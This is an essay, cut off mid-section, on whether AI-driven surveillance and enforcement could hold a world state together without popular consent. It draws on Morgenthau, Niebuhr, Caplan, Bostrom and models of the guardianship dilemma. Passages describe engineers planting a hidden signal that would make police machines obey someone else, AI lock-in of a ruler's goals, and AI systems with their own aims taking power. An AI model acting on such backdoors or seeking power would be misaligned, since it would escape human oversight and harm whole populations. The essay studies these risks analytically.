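# Could AI Enforcement Hold Together a World State Without a World Community?

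## The realist claim that a world state needs a world community

A world state is a single authority over all humanity that can enforce its decisions against any state or group. None has ever existed. The largest empires governed only part of the globe, and the United Nations depends on its members for troops and money and cannot coerce the strongest of them. Proposals for a world state go back centuries but drew unusual attention after 1945, when the atomic bomb made people fear that another war between great powers could end civilisation.

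The political realists, writers who explain politics chiefly by power and interest, took these proposals seriously but argued that it was too early to act on them. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and the German-born political scientist Hans Morgenthau both held that a government must rest on a community. In this debate, a world community is a shared loyalty and a shared sense of justice across peoples, strong enough that most of them accept common rule without force. The realists saw no such community and did not expect one soon. A ruler might try to do without one by conquering the world and ruling it by force, but Morgenthau thought such an empire would be monstrous and weak.

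He wrote when force required people such as soldiers, police, officials and informants. AI raises the possibility of automated enforcement, meaning the use of AI and machines to detect, identify, judge, stop or punish breaches of rules with little or no human labour. Whether automated enforcement defeats the realist argument depends on what the realists thought force could not do.

### Why the bomb made a world state seem necessary

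The case for a world state starts from peace within countries. Citizens of one country rarely go to war with each other, and Morgenthau attributed this to the state above them. States have no such authority above them. Nations could live with this, despite terrible losses, as long as they could expect to survive their wars, but nuclear weapons removed that expectation. If peace between nations has the same requirements as peace within one, nations would have to give up some or all of their sovereignty to a common authority.

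Morgenthau accepted this reasoning and added two steps. Speer (1968), in *Hans Morgenthau and the World State*, laid out the resulting argument: permanent peace requires a world state, a world state requires a world community, and a world community cannot form until statesmen have eased the tensions between their countries through wise diplomacy. The remedy for nuclear war therefore depends on a long process that nuclear war could interrupt at any time.

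Scheuerman, in *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*, argues that the mid-century realists differed sharply from the later scholars who took over the name. The British historian E. H. Carr, for example, thought proposals for a world state premature, but he also thought that new weapons had made strategic frontiers obsolete, and he wanted to move large powers over economic and security policy above the nation. On Scheuerman's reading, the classical realists supported the goal of global government but thought its foundations were missing. They held that any global democracy would need to rest on a mature supranational society, one able to integrate its members as national societies do. Their objection deserves some weight because they wanted the global government they thought unavailable.

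Critics have still found Morgenthau's position incoherent. *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, a review essay on the mid-century realists, describes two such criticisms. Speer complained that Morgenthau described a Hobbesian world, with every nation driven by a lust for power, but then prescribed a Lockean cure, with diplomacy gradually building moral and political bonds. Campbell Craig, writing about the thermonuclear weapons of the late 1950s and early 1960s, saw Morgenthau alternate between describing a world state as out of reach and prescribing it as the only way to prevent thermonuclear war.

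Realists do not seem to contradict themselves when they say that the world needs a state but cannot have one until a world community forms. A doctor can likewise say that a patient needs a transplant and that no donor exists. But if the world needs a state now and the community will not form in time, some people may be tempted to propose building the state without it.

### Niebuhr on where authority comes from

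Three years before the atomic bomb, Niebuhr (1942) wrote an essay on post-war order for *Christianity and Crisis*, the journal he edited. In it he addressed a gentler way of skipping the step of building a world community. His opponents were idealists who expected to set up a world government first, believing that it would "organize the potential world community and make it actual".

Niebuhr thought that some of these idealists ignored the problem of power. They treated national sovereignty as a mistake in legal theory and supposed that better international laws would correct it. Others understood that laws need enforcement and proposed a federation with its own police force. Niebuhr objected that this second proposal assumed a central pool of power "without asking what tributaries are to fill the pool". A police force needs recruits, money and people who will obey its orders. Before the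 federation exists, the nations control all of these, so the federation can have only what the nations already have some reason to give. He argued that nations can sometimes choose B if history has already established the A from which B follows, but that they can choose little beyond that.

The idealists' favourite precedent was the United States, and Niebuhr conceded that no other national history fits their pattern so well. Even there the states gave up part of their sovereignty in the heat of a desperate conflict. They did not at first go as far as they needed to, and when they finally did, many of them kept mental reservations that ended in a civil war. On his account it took that war to prove that the union was irrevocable. (Speer drew a different moral from the same war, that coercion can unify people whom everything else divides.)

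Niebuhr did not oppose the use of force. He held that some dominant power lies at the centre of every society, and he rated the realists who expected a few great powers to organise the world above those who hoped merely to restore a balance between nations. A single new factor can upset an unorganised balance, and he gave German air power as an example. But he denied that force alone could organise the world. Physical force, economic or military, is one ingredient of political power. A government also gains prestige by respecting people's moral aspirations, and he called this prestige an indispensable source of power in its own right. Most people obey a government with prestige willingly, while a government without it has to secure obedience case by case through supervision and punishment.

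He also thought that justice depends on some balance of power. He wrote that rational and moral demands cannot achieve justice where one side is far too strong, and that "unchecked dominant power could become a new source of tyranny". He saw the opposite danger in letting small nations decide policies that they had no power to carry out, which would lead to new anarchy.

Niebuhr's argument against the federalists is a good one. It explains why nations will not give up their independence just because someone has shown them that they should. But it does not cover conquest, which does not require their consent. In the essay, he discusses imposed order only briefly and claims that an Anglo-Saxon empire might be much better than a Nazi one but still not good enough to bring peace to the world. He asserted this more than he argued for it, whereas Morgenthau addressed conquest directly.

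### Morgenthau's three conditions of domestic peace

Morgenthau discusses this claim in *Politics Among Nations*, the 1948 textbook that introduced a generation of American students to international relations. He begins the chapter "The World State" by asking what keeps the peace inside a nation. According to SuperSummary's study guide to a later edition, his answer is a combination of loyalty, justice and power.

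The loyalty he had in mind extends beyond a person's section, meaning their class, region, church or party. Two groups may be political enemies but business partners, and they probably share a language and much of their culture. Because opponents on one question are allies on another, no single quarrel dominates their relationship. They also belong to a larger community that they would rather not destroy to win.

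Groups that expect justice from courts, elections and parliaments can accept a defeat because they believe they will get a fair hearing later. A group that no longer expects justice has much less reason to keep its demands within the law.

Society also needs overwhelming power to restrain those who would still disturb the peace. Morgenthau wrote that it must be able to "nip in the bud all attempts at disturbing the peace". He included in this power both the government's monopoly of violence and social pressure, by which he meant the disapproval of neighbours, colleagues and relatives. So even the coercion that keeps domestic peace comes only partly from the state.

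Morgenthau defined the state as the legal order that determines when society may use its monopoly of organised violence, and he regarded it as only one aspect of society. If people stop believing that they can get justice, and the state's monopoly and laws stop working, the state cannot prevent a civil war. A ruler who lacks loyalty and justice therefore cannot simply make up for them with more power, because much of a ruler's power comes from them.

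To test whether a world state could meet these conditions, Morgenthau borrowed three questions from John Stuart Mill: whether the people would accept the government, whether they would do what was needed to maintain it, and whether they would carry out what it required of them. He answered no to all three. For example, he thought that white people were too racist to accept a world in which non-white peoples held the majority, and that nations would not surrender control over trade and immigration. He concluded that a world state could not exist "without a world community willing and able to support it".

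Speer objected that Morgenthau had turned Mill's three simple questions about willingness into a requirement that a fully developed society already exist. Speer also cited polls from the United States and other Western countries in which between a large minority and a substantial majority, depending on the wording, favoured a world government strong enough to keep the peace. The polls are weak evidence because they left out most of humanity and respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, whereas Morgenthau's examples were all about what people would have to give up. The objection about Mill is stronger. People might obey an authority limited to keeping the peace without feeling much loyalty to humanity, so a world state may need a weaker community than Morgenthau had in mind, though one still strong enough to survive the first decision that took away something a powerful nation cared about.

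Morgenthau also did not think that contact between peoples would produce a world community. He doubted the premise of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, that exchange supports peace. The ancient Greek cities shared a culture and fought each other constantly, as did the cities of Renaissance Italy. During the Cold War, Americans and Russians enjoyed each other's art, with no visible effect on the conflict. The Germans who opposed the Nazis understood German culture very well. In his view, people fight because they want incompatible things, and understanding the other side better may only make this clearer. He had more sympathy for technical agencies that meet needs several nations share, but he did not believe that their services outweighed national interests.

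### The monster and its feet of clay

Morgenthau considered two ways to create a world state without a world community and called both false solutions. The first was to imitate Switzerland or the United States on a global scale. He replied that the Swiss confederation grew out of unique circumstances and that the Americans were already a society before they had a common government. The second was conquest. Rome and other empires had ruled peoples who never chose them, but the conquered societies survived under imperial rule, and some eventually changed their conquerors' culture. He wrote that an empire that conquered the whole world would have to be "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay".

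The phrase joins two judgements that rest on different grounds. The first, that the empire would be a totalitarian monster, follows from the three conditions. A totalitarian government recognises no area of life outside its control and allows no organised opposition. A conqueror of the world would rule people who feel no loyalty to the whole and expect no justice from it. Power is the only one of the three supports of domestic peace he would have, and social pressure would not reinforce it, because a rebel's neighbours would probably sympathise with the rebel. An ordinary government can leave clubs, churches, newspapers and family conversations alone, since most of them do it no harm. In the conquered world a revolt might start in any of them, so the ruler would have a reason to control them all.

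The clay is best understood as the enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police, officials and informants who carry out a ruler's orders, or the machines that replace them. A ruler's force depends on very many people choosing to obey him. In a world without community, these people have the same divided loyalties as everyone else. If he recruits them from the conquered peoples, he arms those with the most reason to turn on him. If he recruits only from his own nation, he has too few for the whole world, and they have to live for decades among populations that hate them. Adding more enforcers doesn't solve the problem, because someone must make them obey too. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to disobey or remove him, which political theorists call the guardianship problem.

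Rome suggests a slower kind of weakness. If conquered societies keep their own languages, religions and memories, they can wait for the one victory they need, while the empire has to keep winning every year. Making a world state last without a world community would therefore require dealing with both the enforcers and the patience of the subjects. A reliable substitute for soldiers would solve the problem of the enforcers. It would not make the subjects loyal, although it might make their disloyalty matter much less.

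### "No technological obstacle"

A passage in the 1948 edition of the same textbook appears to contradict all of this. In the chapter "Total War" (pages 300 to 305), Morgenthau described how mechanised weapons, transport and communications had changed what a conqueror could do. He declared that "no technological obstacle stands in the way of a world-wide empire", provided the ruling nation keeps its superiority in the technology of domination. He thought such an empire could last because its rulers could mould their subjects' minds, crush any revolt before it spread, and control every part of the earth, so that no remote province could serve as a refuge.

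In "Total War", Morgenthau argues that a world empire no longer faces a technological obstacle, yet in "The World State" he argues that one built by conquest would rest on feet of clay. The word "technological" resolves much of the apparent contradiction. Earlier conquerors' orders travelled at the speed of a horse or a ship, a governor could rebel months before the capital heard of it, and mountains, deserts and winters protected distant populations. Aircraft and radio removed these limits, but they did not give anyone a reason to fly the aircraft against a rebellious city. On this reading, Morgenthau could hold both views consistently, because "Total War" concerns what a ruler's equipment can do once people agree to use it, while the verdict on conquest in "The World State" concerns whether they will go on agreeing.

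The reading fits two of his three reasons, speed and reach, because they are matters of equipment. The third, the moulding of minds, is at most partly a matter of equipment. A government that can shape what people believe and want can in principle create the loyalty that the conquered world lacks, and its foundation would then grow stronger with each generation that passed through its schools. On this point the two passages are in tension.

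One might still reconcile the two passages by distinguishing what moulding must achieve in ordinary subjects from what it must achieve in enforcers. A ruler needs most of his subjects only to stay at home, keep quiet and do their jobs, and propaganda with some fear behind it may be enough for that. Enforcers have to act even when no superior is watching, sometimes at personal risk and sometimes against people they pity. Moulding that produces submission could therefore hold the population and still fail with the police. It is uncertain whether Morgenthau would have accepted this distinction, but the two passages contradict each other without one like it.

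Morgenthau's proviso makes his world empire depend on a technological lead, which may not last. When his book appeared in September 1948, only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so the clearest technological lead of the period ended less than a year after the book came out. This suggests that a power will struggle to keep its lead while independent rivals have their own laboratories. It is weaker evidence against a world state that has already closed those laboratories or taken them over. But such a state would still need scientists and engineers to maintain its lead, and guards to watch the scientists, so its superiority in equipment would depend partly on their loyalty.

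As long as every weapon needed a willing person to operate it, one could treat equipment and loyalty as separate problems and say that technology had solved only the first. A machine that carries out orders without a willing person is equipment that takes the place of loyalty. AI matters to Morgenthau's argument more for this reason than for any added speed or reach, which he had already granted the conqueror in 1948.

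### Two claims and five tasks

Morgenthau's phrase about the monster contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The feasibility claim is that no ruler could hold a world state together for long without a world community. The tyranny warning is that any attempt to hold such a state together by force would be totalitarian. Kant had earlier combined similar ideas in his fear of a universal despotism.

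People tend to accept or reject the feasibility claim and the tyranny warning together, perhaps because the warning is easier to live with if the tyranny is bound to fall. If the feasibility claim is false and the tyranny warning true, a forced world state would be possible, terrible and durable, which is worse than anything Morgenthau described. In the reverse case, a fairly mild world state would collapse for lack of support. Evidence that machines can do the work of the police bears on feasibility, but it does not show that the resulting state would be tolerable.

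They also differ in what would refute them. "For long" in the feasibility claim has no exact length, but a world state that survived the death of its founders and then a generation or two of ordinary politics would count heavily against the claim. Refuting the tyranny warning would require showing that a ruler could impose a world state by force and still keep it limited, for instance to disarmament, leaving everything else to the nations. This is harder than it sounds, given Niebuhr's remarks on balance. An oppressive government in a system of states has to contend with neighbours, exiles and foreign critics, but a world state has none of these, so whatever restrains it must come from within.

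The feasibility claim becomes easier to test when one asks what a ruler without a world community would actually have to do.

1. Gain the monopoly of force. This is one authority's exclusive command of the means of coercion, with no rival able to resist it. A world state has to take it from governments that already have armies, several of them with nuclear weapons.
2. Watch the population. A ruler whom most people reject cannot wait for revolts to happen. He needs preventive repression, which means stopping opposition before it acts by detecting and disabling those likely to organise it.
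3. Staff the enforcement. One enforcer for every thousand people would mean about eight million enforcers in a world of eight billion, and a hostile population might require many times that ratio.
4. Keep the enforcers loyal. This is the guardianship problem, and on the reading given above it is where Morgenthau's monster stands on clay.
5. Outlast its founders. Rulers die, heirs quarrel, and a system built around one person's authority may not survive the funeral. A regime that solved this problem completely would have reached lock-in, a state of affairs in which a regime or its goals can no longer be changed from inside or outside.

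A ruler has to succeed at all five tasks, but they conflict when people carry them out. Close watching needs more staff, and a larger staff, including the spies who watch the others, contains more people who might refuse an order or join a plot. A ruler may divide his forces so that no commander can overthrow him, but divided forces are slower to put down a revolt, and when he dies they leave each possible heir with an army. If machines took over most of the watching and enforcing, the number of people whose loyalty mattered would fall, perhaps from millions to the few thousand who design, command and repair the machines, but each of them would have far more power to betray him than any policeman ever had.

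## Arguments that AI could replace consent in a world state

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, possibly in an established democracy. Its argument, like Morgenthau's verdict on conquest, is based on rulers' dependence on soldiers and officials. AI that removed this dependence would help a ruler keep power as well as seize it.

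For a world state, the argument would go like this:

1. A ruler whom most people reject can lose power to foreign rivals, to his subjects, to his enforcers, or in a fight over who comes after him.
2. A world state has no foreign rivals.
3. Machines can watch everyone closely enough to find organised opposition while it is still small.
4. Machines can judge and coerce the people they find, so the ruler needs few human enforcers or none.
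5. Engineers can fix the machines' goals, copy them exactly and check every copy, so the machines will not refuse orders, split into factions or change course when the ruler dies.
6. So a ruler with such machines can hold a world state together without anyone's consent.

The conclusion is that the feasibility claim is false. The argument assumes that the ruler already has a monopoly of force. Its steps come from different writers, most of whom were concerned with other problems.

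### Heirs and outsiders

The economist Bryan Caplan made the case for step 2 in *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, before AI was a large part of the discussion. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but Caplan holds that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power. The rest served to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. If he is right, a ruler who settled for harmless subjects could keep power with much less violence than Stalin or Mao used. He could also skip the moulding of minds that Morgenthau expected of a conqueror.

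Many of these regimes still softened or fell. Caplan's explanation, which he quoted in a 2005 blog post on the economics site Econlib, is that succession decides how long such a regime lasts. A founder may never waver, but his successors might. As long as free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to learn from them or fall dangerously behind. The people who do the learning read foreign books, meet foreigners and see how others live, and they are also likely to run the country next. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

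A world state escapes the dilemma because it has no rival to fall behind and no foreign country for a future leader to visit. This seems right about foreign countries, but people can also compare their rulers with past ones or with those of the next province. If a world state governed Brazil more gently than Poland, Poles would still have an example of better rule. So the ruler would have to treat everyone about equally badly or keep the provinces from learning about each other. North Korea also suggests that the dilemma is less strict than Caplan made it, since its ruling family has passed power down twice despite having a rich and free Korea across the border.

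Caplan's argument also covers only heirs who lose their faith. Heirs who keep it may still fight each other for the throne, and having no foreign enemy might make them more willing to. A world government does nothing about this, so step 5 has to deal with it.

### The cost of watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers global surveillance as a possible protection against technologies that by default devastate the civilisation that invents them. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and calls such a technology a black ball. In one of his examples, "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, each able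 to destroy a city.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from causing it and no one can reliably stop states. General protection would require extremely effective preventive policing inside every country and a global authority strong enough to make every country adopt it. Bostrom does not judge whether this would be desirable overall, but he says that a single dominant superpower able to impose the scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough for the hypothesis's purposes.

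Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a scheme called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name on purpose. The tag uploads its recordings continuously, and AI classifies the wearer's activity in real time. When something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to an officer at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Encryption would not help a plotter much, because the cameras would record what the plotter typed.

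Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the scheme would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the bill would be about $1.08 trillion. That is about 1.2% of that year's world output at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion), slightly more than he claims, or about 0.8% if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries (roughly $130 trillion). A world state could afford either, so the difference matters little to the argument. It matters much more whether $140 is realistic, and Bostrom does not derive the figure. At ten times the price, the scheme would take between 8% and 12% of world output.

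The price depends partly on how much footage people have to review. Suppose there are eight billion wearers, and each officer reviews one feed at a time for 2,000 hours a year.

| Footage per wearer that an officer must review | Officers needed worldwide |
|---|---|
| All of it, day and night | 35 billion |
| Ten minutes a month | 8 million |
| Ten minutes a year | 670,000 |
| One minute a year | 67,000 |

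The scheme would need more than four watchers for every person watched if AI didn't filter the recordings, but a filter that flags ten minutes per person each month would reduce this to one officer per thousand people. Bostrom's price works out to $140,000 a year per thousand people, which would have to cover that officer, a thousand tags, the computing, and anyone sent to intervene. A better filter would cut both the wage bill and the number of watchers who might prove disloyal.

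But political opposition would be harder to detect than bomb-making. Bostrom says that the feasibility of his scheme depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the system can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. Political organising is hard to tell apart from such behaviour, because a conspiracy in its first weeks consists of people talking at home. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people is organising against the ruler, and that the filter catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It would flag 800,000 opponents and about 80 million innocent people, or a hundred innocent people for each opponent.

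Bostrom uses the same ratio. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. People who might accept this to save their cities would hardly accept it to save a ruler they already reject. The ruler could still lock up that many people, or he could ban meetings altogether so that the filter has less to tell apart. Either way he would make new enemies, and step 3 would depend on his catching them faster than he makes them.

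### Machines that judge and coerce

Bostrom's Panopticon still employs human officers and police. An officer who sympathises with the people under surveillance can decide that a suspicious conversation was harmless. AI systems and human overseers monitor the officers, which helps against individual abuse but less against sympathy that the overseers share. To reach step 4, the ruler has to remove people from both the decision and the arrest.

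AI could replace consent most directly through autonomous weapons. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says these may put whole armies in the hands of one person. In an ordinary army, an order to fire on a crowd passes through generals, captains and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. Suppose the order needs ten people to pass it on or carry it out, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The order then goes through about 60% of the time. If machines that do not refuse replace all but one of these people, it goes through 95% of the time. The argument assumes that AI systems would be this obedient, which is an empirical question.

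There is a further gap in step 4, because rulers need people to work as well as to enforce. Workers who grow the food and run the power stations can stop doing so, and a ruler cannot shoot them all without ruining himself. Bostrom touches on this in a note about rulers who might kill large parts of their own population. Today this would usually backfire on them by provoking revolts and crashing the economy. He imagines that a centralised AI police force and robots able to replace human workers could remove both restraints. (He adds that the motive would probably weaken too, since a ruler with such a police force would not need to kill people to stay in power, and an automated economy could keep everyone comfortable cheaply.)

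A world state might well have robot police long before it had robot farmers, engineers and nurses. In that period its subjects would still have some leverage, though less than strikers have now. A strike works partly because nobody can tell who started it and partly because the employer cannot replace everyone at once. Surveillance would let the ruler single out the organisers, but he would still need most of the workers back soon and might have to offer them something. This would be a kind of consent, although a much weaker one than a world community would provide.

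### Copying the ruler's goals

80,000 Hours argues that a dictator could give an AI full control of the army, the surveillance system and the state's cyber weapons, and direct it to keep pursuing his goals after his death. AI systems can last much longer than dictators, and techniques such as digital error correction could keep the AI's goals and methods constant, which would result in lock-in. 80,000 Hours calls *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could use AI to entrench himself in this way.

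Human institutions pass on their purposes by teaching them, and each generation understands them a little differently. A computer file need not change at all, and engineers can check it for changes in ways that no priesthood or party has been able to check its doctrine. They can compute a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does, and compare it with the original as often as they like. They can also keep several copies and restore any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption in a given year, the chance that two or more are corrupted that year is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that three or more are corrupted is about 0.001%.

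The arithmetic covers only accidental changes. Someone with access to all the copies could alter five almost as easily as three. An unchanged file also does not guarantee unchanged conduct, since the machines will meet situations the founder never thought about. If he told them to preserve public order and people later spend most of their lives in virtual worlds, the machines will have to decide whether order there counts. An AI that could keep learning would handle such cases better, but learning changes the system, which the checksums were meant to prevent.

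Whether identical copies stay united also depends on their goal. If every machine aims to preserve the regime, the copies have no conflicting goals to fight over, although they may still disagree about the facts. But if every machine aims to obey its commander, copies under different commanders will fight each other as soon as the commanders do. The ruler therefore has to build in loyalty to a single person, office or set of instructions. If the machines are loyal to a person, someone has to take over his role when he dies, and his relatives and generals can fight over who does. If they are loyal to a set of instructions with no human successor, there is no position to fight over, but no human is ruling either. Lock-in completely solves the succession problem only in this last case, and many rulers might not want that arrangement, especially dictators who have spent their lives making sure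 that nobody could act without them.

### The odds that proponents give

Writers who take this danger seriously do not think it likely. In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also warned that people who want a world government to protect against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

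These estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5% comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly over ten centuries. But their agreement is weak evidence, since both figures are largely guesswork and measure slightly different things. Caplan's covers only a government of the whole world, while 80,000 Hours would also count a regime that dominated a substantial part of it.

The second estimate is so low because 80,000 Hours multiplies the probabilities of several steps. One is the chance that a dictator would succeed in entrenching himself, given that it is technically possible and that he tries. 80,000 Hours puts this at 5%, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. A ruler who already holds the monopoly of force has overcome most of that resistance, so his chance of keeping a world state should be higher than 5%, perhaps much higher. The low overall figures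 therefore reflect doubts about whether anyone will gain a world state at least as much as doubts about whether they could keep it, and they give the feasibility claim little support.

### Wendt on struggle without recognition

The political scientist Alexander Wendt gives a reason to think that such a regime would fail anyway. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argued that history tends towards a world state because people and groups struggle for recognition, an idea he took from Hegel. To recognise someone is to treat them as a person with standing of their own, whose claims count. People who are denied recognition grow resentful and eventually fight for it, even when they are fed and safe. In Wendt's view, the struggle can end only in a world state that recognises everyone. A world empire held together by force would deny its subjects recognition, so the struggle would continue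 and the empire could not be the final stage of history.

Rule by machines looks like a very bad case of what Wendt describes. People can argue with a human policeman or shame him, even though he may despise them, but subjects of an automated state have nobody to address. If Wendt is right about human motives, more efficient enforcement would leave the wish to rebel unchanged or strengthen it.

An advocate of the AI argument can accept all of this and reply that no struggle can succeed if the ruler always detects it. Wendt's argument gives reasons to expect attempts, and the ruler only needs to defeat them. But even a small chance of defeat adds up over time. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 63% chance of falling within a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 10% within a century and 63% within a thousand years. If subjects never stop trying and the yearly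 chance never declines, the regime is certain to fall eventually.

The yearly chance that the regime falls might well decline, though, because the ruler learns of a weakness from each failed revolt and has the rest of the regime's life to repair it. Suppose the chance is 1% a year in the first decade and halves in every decade after that. The chance that the regime ever falls is then only about 18%. Endless struggle therefore implies eventual success only if the rebels learn at least roughly as fast as the ruler does, and people who cannot talk in private will not learn very fast.

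The reply still relies heavily on detection, but some resistance succeeds without secrecy. If a hundred million people took off their tags on the same morning, the system would detect it within seconds, but the ruler would still need the capacity to respond to a hundred million people. Surveillance would make such a protest hard to organise, but it might not need organising, because people can all react to the same public event, such as a massacre or the ruler's funeral. The ruler therefore needs enough machines to deal with mass resistance as well as everyday dissent. Wendt's argument also applies to the engineers who maintain those machines, since they want recognition as much as anyone and have better means of fighting for it.

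### Whoever builds the machines

The more serious objection seems to be that automation only moves the loyalty problem to the few thousand people who build, update and command the machines. An engineer could train the machines to obey someone other than the ruler on receiving a certain signal, and this might go undetected until the signal came. Because every machine runs the same software, the ruler could then lose his whole police force at once.

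One reply is that such a small group is much easier to control than several million police. The ruler can watch them day and night, make them rich and keep their families nearby. He can also divide the work so that none of them understands the whole system. These measures would probably help a good deal, but dividing the work makes mistakes harder to find, and engineers who live as hostages have an unusually strong motive to get rid of the ruler.

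Another approach is to divide control of the system. Bostrom discusses "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system operates only if several independent parties give permission and each sees only the information it needs. He proposes it as a safeguard for the public, to prevent a well-meant system from being used for tyranny. It could also protect a ruler against a single traitor. This protection requires the parties to be independent, since anyone who controlled them all would control the system. But if they are independent, the ruler can't act without their agreement, so he still governs by consent, though only that of a dozen people.

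The ruler might instead replace the engineers with AI systems, but he would then have to trust AI that he is badly placed to check. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, made this point about *AI-enabled coups*. Someone who tries to seize power with AI has to rely on it and cannot easily use humans to keep it under control, because most humans oppose what he is doing. The commenter inferred that such an attempt would make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take power for themselves. The same would hold for keeping power in a world state without a world community. An accepted government could let thousands of outside experts search its machines for faults and expect most of them to report what they found, but a hated one would have to expect some of them to keep the most useful faults to exploit later.

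AI systems could check each other, but the copying in step 5 makes this harder. Because the copies are identical, they do not form factions, but they also share every flaw. A copy that would betray the ruler under some unusual condition is therefore unlikely to report that the others would too. Systems built separately, by different methods, would make better inspectors. However, they might also disagree about what the regime requires, and the ruler would then face armed factions, as rulers always have. He can reduce either danger by accepting more of the other, but it is not obvious that any mixture would keep both small for as long as he wants the state to last.

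## What formal models and past regimes show about ruling by force

Political scientists have tried to model when the people who guard a ruler turn on him. The question applies to engineers as well as soldiers. The models are simple, but we can use them to ask what changes when the guards protect a world state.

### When an army turns on its ruler

Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015). In Svolik's account, armies use their capacity for violence to demand policies they like, and a coup can follow when officers believe that the ruler has broken the bargain. They may be wrong, because they cannot see everything the government does. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that this uncertainty explains much,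 since armies can easily see the size of their own budgets and usually help to set them. They think the problem is that officers know how dangerous the enemy is and the ruler does not.

In the model, a ruler chooses a general of competence θ and gives him resources m, so the army's strength is θm. The ruler's own defences have strength 1, and a threat from outside the government, foreign or domestic, has strength T. Each side in a fight wins with a probability equal to its share of the combined strength, so the army beats the ruler's defences with probability θm/(θm + 1) and the threat with probability θm/(θm + T).

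A general who stays loyal and defeats the threat receives b, his benefit from the existing order, which lies between 0 and 1. If he seizes power and then defeats the threat, he receives 1. A coup costs him c whether or not it works, and he gets no benefit if he loses either fight. Comparing the two choices shows that he stays loyal only if

T ≥ (θm/c) × [θm/(θm + 1) − (b + c)].

A larger threat makes the army more loyal, because a general who captures the palace then has to face the same enemy. McMahon and Slantchev illustrate their results with b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. At those values, an army three times as strong as the ruler's defences stays loyal only if the threat's strength is at least 2. With no threat, the general rebels if his army is more than about 1.2 times as strong as the ruler's defences.

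A world ruler has no foreign enemies, so the only threat that could keep his army loyal is his own population. Every improvement in preventive repression reduces that threat. If surveillance made the population completely passive, the army would lose one of its reasons to stay loyal.

The absence of outsiders also helps the ruler. In Levine and Modica's theory of how hegemonies rise and fall, a single power dominates a region less of the time when outside influence on the region is stronger. They point to Europe, where England, with about 8% of the continent's population, kept intervening on the weaker side. China's Mongol neighbours, by contrast, had less than half a percent of China's population. A world state has no outsiders to help rebels, but it also has no outside threat to unite the ruler and his army.

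The ruler can reduce the risk of a coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, no coup happens when both sides know how large the threat is, because the ruler gives the general too little to rebel with, even if this leaves the army too weak for its job. Coups happen when only the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler equips him for a large one that turns out to be small. Better surveillance would let the ruler estimate the threat himself and reduce the general's advantage in information. The ruler can also choose generals from a privileged group, as Saddam Hussein did with Sunni Arabs, or watch them so closely that plotting becomes very risky. If b and c add up to at least 1, the general never rebels.

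McMahon and Slantchev also mention that some armies may be too large and complicated for anyone to organise a coup, which might explain why the Soviet, North Korean and Chinese armies stayed out of power. They think this is exceptional because few countries could maintain such an army, though a world state could. But size and complexity protect against a coup because a plotter would have to win over or neutralise a great many other officers, and someone who gained control of a machine army would not need to.

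Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also betray a ruler by refusing to fight off a popular uprising, and that competent armies have little reason to save him because they often survive his fall intact. Engineers would probably have little reason to save him either, since whoever replaced him would still need people who understood the machines. A world ruler might try to make sure that his engineers would fall with him, for example by involving them in his crimes, but that would work only if the next ruler could not credibly offer them a pardon.

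### How few supporters a world ruler could have

McMahon and Slantchev take the state's borders as given. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, treat the number of states as the result of a trade-off. Large states have economies of scale, but their people differ more in what they want from government. The lecture slides *The Size and Number of Nations* (2013) work through a simple version.

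Imagine that everyone in the world lives along a line of length 1, evenly spaced. Distance can represent geography or disagreement about what government should do. N equal states divide the line, and each provides one public good at its midpoint for a fixed cost k, however many people share it. A citizen's well-being is

u = y + g − al − t,

where y is income, g is the benefit of the public good, l is the citizen's distance from it, a measures how much that distance matters, and t is tax. With N states, the average distance is 1/(4N) and the tax that covers the cost is Nk. The number of states that makes average well-being highest is √(a/4k). It rises with disagreement and falls with the cost of government.

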